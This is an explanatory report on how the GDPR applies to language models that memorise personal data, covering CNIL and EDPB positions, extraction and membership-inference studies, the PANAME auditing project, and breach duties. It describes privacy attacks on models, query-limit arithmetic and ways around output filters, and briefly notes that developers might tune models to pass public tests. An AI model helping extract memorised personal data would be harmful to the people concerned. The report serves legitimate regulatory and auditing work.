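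When the models went through a suitably large dataset once, as is common in large training runs, the attack's highest score was 0.699, against a model with 85 million parameters. It scored only 0.553 against the largest model. Over ten passes through the same data, its score against a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797. This supports the CNIL's concern about duplicates, and about fine-tuning if the developer goes over a small dataset several times.

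The researchers then took the 1,000 records that the attack most confidently labelled as members of one training set. Of these, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected from guessing, since half the candidates were members. If only 1% of the candidates had been members, as in the invented example, then at the same error rates about 2% of the records labelled as members would have been labelled correctly.

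Hayes and colleagues could not extract any of the 713 records with meaningful probability. Even the easiest record would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extraction. A provider that tests only for regurgitation could therefore miss a membership risk. The CNIL also warns that resistance to one type of attack does not predict resistance to another. Both studies used models far smaller than the largest commercial ones, so their results are a weak basis for calling a large model anonymous.

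### The case that models store no personal data

Hamburg's data protection authority took the opposite view five months before the EDPB's Opinion, in a discussion paper titled *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). The paper's first thesis, quoted in poklaszlo's *Do large language models store personal data?* (2024), is that merely storing a large language model is not processing under the GDPR, because the model contains no personal data. The main reason, quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024), is that a trained model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals".

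The Hamburg authority did not exempt chatbots built on these models. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*, people can still ask providers or operators for information, correction or deletion concerning a system's inputs and outputs.

Some respondents to the CNIL's questionnaire agreed with Hamburg. One argued that no link exists between a model's parameters and particular people, that extracted data are uncertain and that reconstructing them takes a lot of work. Another argument was that excluding models from the GDPR would leave no gap, because it would still cover training and use. Critics of the extraction studies said that the attacks needed specialist skills and unusual conditions, such as access to some of the training data, and that they yielded little. Researchers could confirm the results only because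 they had the original data.

In response to the argument about parameters, the EDPB says that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, since software may be able to recover it. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) cites research showing that some language models store facts, including personal data. Germany's federal data protection authority, the BfDI (2025), also states that models can reproduce personal information word for word from their training data.

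The claim that there would be no gap is also doubtful, because on Hamburg's view the GDPR would not cover a company that only stores a model, even if an intruder who copied it could extract patients' letters.

The criticism of the studies is more persuasive, because cost and skill are part of the legal test. If an attack on a particular model would take rare expertise and produce almost nothing, the provider has a good argument that the model is anonymous. That argument depends on the model, so it does not justify exempting all models. The CNIL's final position is close to that of a respondent who wanted the GDPR to apply unless the provider could demonstrate no risk of regurgitation or attack.

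### PANAME

Many respondents complained that the tests were expensive and that no standard method existed. In June 2025 the CNIL and three partners launched PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models), an 18-month project to build a software library for such tests. PEReN, a French government centre for digital expertise, is mainly responsible for developing it. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, contributes its knowledge of attacks, and the research project IPoP leads the scientific work. The partners plan to release all or part of the library as open source.

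The CNIL's *Test de la librairie PANAME* (2026) invites companies, laboratories and public bodies to try the library for free. The partners scheduled a workshop for 13 April 2026, with results from the first tests due in June. The application form asks whether participants could supply comparison models, which some attacks require. Small firms could find this difficult, since Hayes and colleagues used 128 for each target. The partners also warn that testing a model may involve processing personal data, in which case the participant is the controller and needs a legal basis.

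The partners planned to publish the library in autumn 2026, but there was no sign of a public release by early December. Once available, the library should make testing cheaper and results easier to compare. Some respondents to the questionnaire warned that developers might optimise their models to pass publicly known tests.

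## Can a system built on such a model escape the GDPR, and what if the assessment is wrong?

According to the CNIL, the use of a system can fall outside the GDPR even if the model inside it is not anonymous. This requires that nobody can reach the model through the system, and that the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data by using the system is insignificant. Whoever holds the model still has duties under the GDPR. If the assessment later proves wrong, the provider may have to report a data breach, but it is not automatically at fault.

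### The system-level route

In its flowcharts, the CNIL (2025) says the provider of a non-anonymous model can either comply with the GDPR or enclose the model in a system with safeguards strong enough to prevent extraction. If the safeguards work, the provider may presume that use of the system is outside the GDPR. New evidence can overturn that presumption.

In the CNIL's earlier example, a hospital's report-writing model had memorised personal data from public text. Suppose the hospital offers this model to a clinic as an online service. The clinic's doctors type in notes and receive draft reports, while the model stays on the hospital's servers.

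The hospital must make sure that no user, even a malicious one, can access the model directly or recover it by means reasonably likely to be used. The other safeguards depend on this, because anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the filters.

The hospital can also restrict access to the service. Respondents to the CNIL's 2024 questionnaire mentioned limiting the number of queries, filtering out malicious prompts and blocking attackers' accounts. Suppose a well-chosen prompt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a particular person's record. An attacker would need about 69,000 attempts for a 50% chance of success. At 100 queries a day, one account would take almost two years, but 1,000 accounts would take less than a day, so a query limit achieves little if anyone can open accounts freely.

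Another safeguard is to alter the model's outputs. Respondents suggested withholding the scores that a language model gives to each possible next word, since an attacker can use them to judge whether the model was trained on a particular text. They also suggested software that detects and changes replies containing personal data. A filter that blocks telephone numbers written in digits may still let through numbers spelled out in words, so the CNIL suggests that the provider's theoretical analysis cover known ways around filters.

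The CNIL's last group of measures includes encrypting the model, logging access to it and using strong authentication. Logging can help the hospital notice an attack and stop it, but does not itself prevent extraction. Encryption protects a stored copy, but the system normally has to decrypt the model to run it, so an administrator may still be able to access it.

Most models trained on personal data need attack tests, but the CNIL requires them for every system of this kind. The provider already knows, or must assume, that someone could extract data from the model, so its claim that the GDPR doesn't apply to the system depends entirely on the safeguards. The tests can include attempts to reach the model through the system, as well as the attacks used on models. Otherwise the provider chooses and runs the tests much as it would for a model.

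The provider should document its safeguards, the test results and any remaining risks. The CNIL recommends sharing or publishing enough of this documentation for users to verify that they are not processing personal data contained in the model. For anonymous models, it treats such sharing only as good practice. The stronger recommendation for systems built on non-anonymous models makes sense, because the clinic cannot see what protects a model on the hospital's servers. Some respondents to the questionnaire noted that documentation can help attackers. The hospital could limit that risk by publishing its test methods and results without the exact filter rules.

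### Whose processing escapes?

The EDPB's Opinion supports this route only in part. The EDPB says an assessment of a model's anonymity should also consider direct access to the model (paragraph 44). It adds that measures applied to outputs may make personal data harder to obtain through queries without reducing the risk of direct extraction (paragraph 53). Filters can therefore help with only one of the EDPB's two conditions for anonymity, and a model behind a filter can still contain personal data.

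The CNIL does not claim otherwise, since it exempts only the use of the system, not the model. But the EDPB describes no such exemption. In paragraph 132, it treats filters and access limits that a deployer cannot circumvent as factors in weighing the deployer's legitimate interest against people's rights. That balancing is necessary only if the GDPR applies. However, the EDPB accepts that limited access and legal safeguards can affect which means of identification are reasonably likely to be used. The CNIL has extended that reasoning from models to the use of systems.

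The clinic in the example has a good argument that it does not process the memorised data, because it never holds the model's parameters and cannot extract anything from them. The hospital stores the parameters and its administrators can access them, so it still needs a legal basis and adequate security for the model. The CNIL does not set out this division between customer and host, but it says that GDPR obligations apply to anyone who supplies a non-anonymous model, even if the customer plans to enclose it in a protective system.

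The same reasoning gives different results for other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Can use of the system escape? | Who still has duties for the model? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider runs the model and customers use it online | Yes, if tests show that extraction is insignificant | The provider |
| The customer installs the system on its own servers | Only if the customer's staff cannot recover the model, which is hard to show | The supplier, and the customer if it can reach the model |
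| A company builds an online service on a model that anyone can download | Probably not, because users can download the same model and attack it without the safeguards | The publisher and anyone who holds a copy |

The exemption is also limited to data that the model memorised in training. The clinic does not have to justify processing those data or answer requests about them. The GDPR still applies to the clinic's use of its notes, which are personal data about its patients, and to the draft reports.

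### EDPS v SRB and the Digital Omnibus

About six weeks after the CNIL published its sheets, the EU Court of Justice gave the clinic's argument more support. Its judgment of 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB* clarified how pseudonymised data is classified, according to a newsletter from the law firm DWF (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and kept the key to the codes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU institutions, objected that the SRB had not told people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

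The Court held that pseudonymised data may not be personal for a recipient who has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the people concerned, even though the data remain personal for whoever holds the key. But the Court assessed the SRB's duty to inform people from the SRB's own position at the time it collected the comments, so Deloitte's inability to identify the commenters did not release the SRB from that duty.

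The case did not involve AI, but its reasoning suggests that the GDPR can apply to the hospital's processing of memorised data without applying to the clinic's use of the system. The comparison is imperfect because Deloitte could read the comments but not tell who wrote them, whereas memorised text may include a person's name, so anyone who extracts it can identify that person. The clinic's argument therefore depends on its inability to extract the data. The Court also restated that data can become personal when their holder makes them available to someone who can identify the people concerned. A deployer that opens a chatbot to the public therefore has to consider what its users could extract, as well as what its own staff could.

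On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. One amendment would change the GDPR's definition of personal data so that information is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person with the means it is reasonably likely to use. The information would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. This would help a deployer that cannot extract data from a model and weaken the argument that the deployer must consider more capable users.

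In a joint opinion, the EDPB and the EDPS urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition, according to an April newsletter that still describes the Omnibus as a proposal (DWF, 2026). The EDPB had also planned guidelines on anonymisation, which could explain how the Court's approach applies to models. Its 2024 Opinion relied on guidance from 2014, under which the test is whether anyone could single out a person, link records or infer information. It is unclear whether lawmakers had finished work on the Omnibus, or the EDPB on its guidelines, by December 2026. Until an amendment takes effect, deployers have to apply the existing definition as the Court interprets it.

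### Duties when the GDPR applies

If a model is not anonymous and the system built on it does not escape the GDPR either, the CNIL expects everyone who handles or uses the model, including distributors and deployers, to comply with the GDPR. Each controller needs a legal basis, such as legitimate interest, for its own processing. The level of protection required depends on the data that someone could extract, so a model that has memorised public officials' names needs less protection than one that has memorised diagnoses.

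Controllers must also tell people about the data the model has memorised. In *AI and GDPR* (2025), which announced its recommendations on people's rights, the CNIL accepts a general notice on a website in some cases, especially if the provider took the data from third parties and cannot contact people individually. Under the CNIL's checklist, the notice for a generative model should also cover the risk of regurgitation, the measures against it and ways to seek redress.

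Requests from individuals are harder to handle because a model has no file under each person's name. Suppose a woman asks the hospital whether its model has memorised her address. The checklist recommends that the hospital query the model with prompts based on details she supplies, and delete any extra details afterwards. If the hospital finds her data in the training set but not in the model, it should warn her that the model may still have memorised it.

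If she is entitled to have the data erased, the hospital should in principle retrain the model. It can retrain periodically to handle several requests at once. It should then give users the new version, and it can require them by contract to keep their version up to date. If retraining would be disproportionate, the hospital can use output filters instead. The CNIL prefers filters that apply general rules against generating personal data, rather than a blacklist of people who have made requests. These filters leave the data in the model, so the hospital's other duties continue.

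The CNIL also accepts that cost or technical difficulty can sometimes justify refusing a request, and says it may allow flexible deadlines. No respondent to the CNIL's questionnaire thought providers should always have to retrain, and some thought requiring this was always disproportionate. Others would require retraining for small models, or where tests had confirmed memorisation and no other safeguard existed. Several respondents considered machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular data without full retraining, too immature to rely on.

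Who should act is less clear when several organisations are involved. Many respondents wanted this decided case by case. One suggestion was that providers should answer requests about models they run as online services, and another was that customers who fine-tune a model should answer requests about their version. For published models, one view was that the provider should remain responsible because only it can issue an update. But a customer that has already fine-tuned the old version may have to repeat that work on the new one.

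In *AI* (2025), its announcement of the July sheets, the CNIL promised to address these questions in recommendations on the supply chain, non-anonymous models and open source, which would follow in the second half of 2025 with a public consultation. The subject was still on the CNIL's programme for 2026, according to Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda*.

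The CNIL's English-language news list, *Artificial intelligence*, includes neither the new sheet nor any enforcement decision about a model's status among its items from late May to 3 December 2026. A French text could still exist, since the English versions of the July 2025 sheets took more than five months to appear. In the meantime, suppliers and customers can use contracts to decide who answers requests and who distributes updates, but a contract cannot remove duties that the GDPR gives to a controller.

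The CNIL has built a tool called Genmod for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It released the tool in November 2025 and updated it on 26 August 2026 (CNIL, *AI*, 2026). Users can look up a model's ancestors, from which it was developed, and its descendants, which other developers made by fine-tuning it or combining it with other models. If tests show that a model has memorised someone's data, users can therefore find other models that may have retained it.

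The tool uses public information from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the CNIL can now update it weekly. It cannot show whether a particular descendant retains the data, which would take further tests. It also cannot trace private copies that never appear on the platform.

### Models trained on unlawfully processed data

A model's status also matters if its developer had no right to use the training data. The EDPB considers three scenarios, which differ in whether the model retains personal data and in who uses the model afterwards.

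Suppose a company trains a model on a leaked patient database without a legal basis, and the model retains some of the records. The EDPB leaves data protection authorities to assess case by case how the unlawful training affects the same company's later use of the model. An order to delete the records would stop the company from using them in the model. If the company relies on legitimate interest for the later use, the authority should consider the unlawful training in the balancing test, partly because patients would not expect such a use.

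In the second scenario, another company acquires the model and deploys it. The deployer must be able to show that its own processing is lawful, so the EDPB expects it to check, to an appropriate degree, how the developer obtained the data. It should ask whether the data came from a breach and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The check should be more detailed where the risks to people are higher. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must declare that they comply with EU data protection law. Authorities may take this declaration into account, but it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

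In the third scenario, the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it. If operating the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that operation, and the unlawful training does not affect it. The deployer must still comply with the GDPR for any new personal data it collects from users. The developer needs evidence that the model is anonymous.

One objection is that a company could profit from data it had no right to use. The EDPB answers that authorities can still act against the original training. Their powers include fines and, where proportionate, orders to erase a dataset or even a model. An order to erase an anonymous model would probably be hard to justify, however, because erasing it would not remove anyone's personal data. The deterrent would then depend mainly on the size of the fine.

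A deployer that relies on the CNIL's system-level route cannot assume it is in the third scenario, because the model behind the safeguards still contains personal data. The deployer could argue that its own use involves none of those data. But that argument is risky because the EDPB treats filters as a balancing factor, so the deployer would be wise to check the model's origins anyway.

### When an anonymity assessment proves wrong

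A provider may conclude in good faith that a model is anonymous and later learn that someone can extract personal data from it. The provider may have overlooked a weakness, or attack techniques may have improved. The CNIL therefore recommends that providers regularly check that their analysis still holds, and considers it good practice to give users a way to report incidents. Respondents to the CNIL's questionnaire suggested repeating the analysis after retraining, after a change in how people access the model, or when a new type of attack appears. One proposed a review every three years for high-risk processing.

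Suppose a researcher finds a new way to make the hospital's assistant reveal patients' diagnoses. The CNIL says the hospital should prevent further use of the weakness and try to find out whether anyone else has exploited it. The hospital must also decide whether a personal data breach has occurred. If so, it must document the breach and, if people are likely to be at risk, notify the CNIL within 72 hours. If the risk is high, it must also inform the patients. The Digital Omnibus would require notification to the authority only for high-risk breaches and extend the deadline to 96 hours.

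A breach does not prove that the hospital broke the law. The CNIL says a provider may avoid liability if it carried out and documented a sufficient analysis, an unforeseeable technical advance made the extraction possible, and the provider responded properly. A provider that had ignored a published attack on similar models would have a much weaker defence. Even a provider that was not at fault can no longer treat its model as anonymous if the extraction method is reasonably likely to be used, so it needs a legal basis for the model and has to respect people's rights over the data in it.

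Depending on how serious the incident is and whether it involved infringements, the CNIL may require the provider to retrain or withdraw the model. This can work for an online service, where the provider controls the only copy. If others have downloaded the model, withdrawing it stops new downloads from the provider but does not erase their copies.
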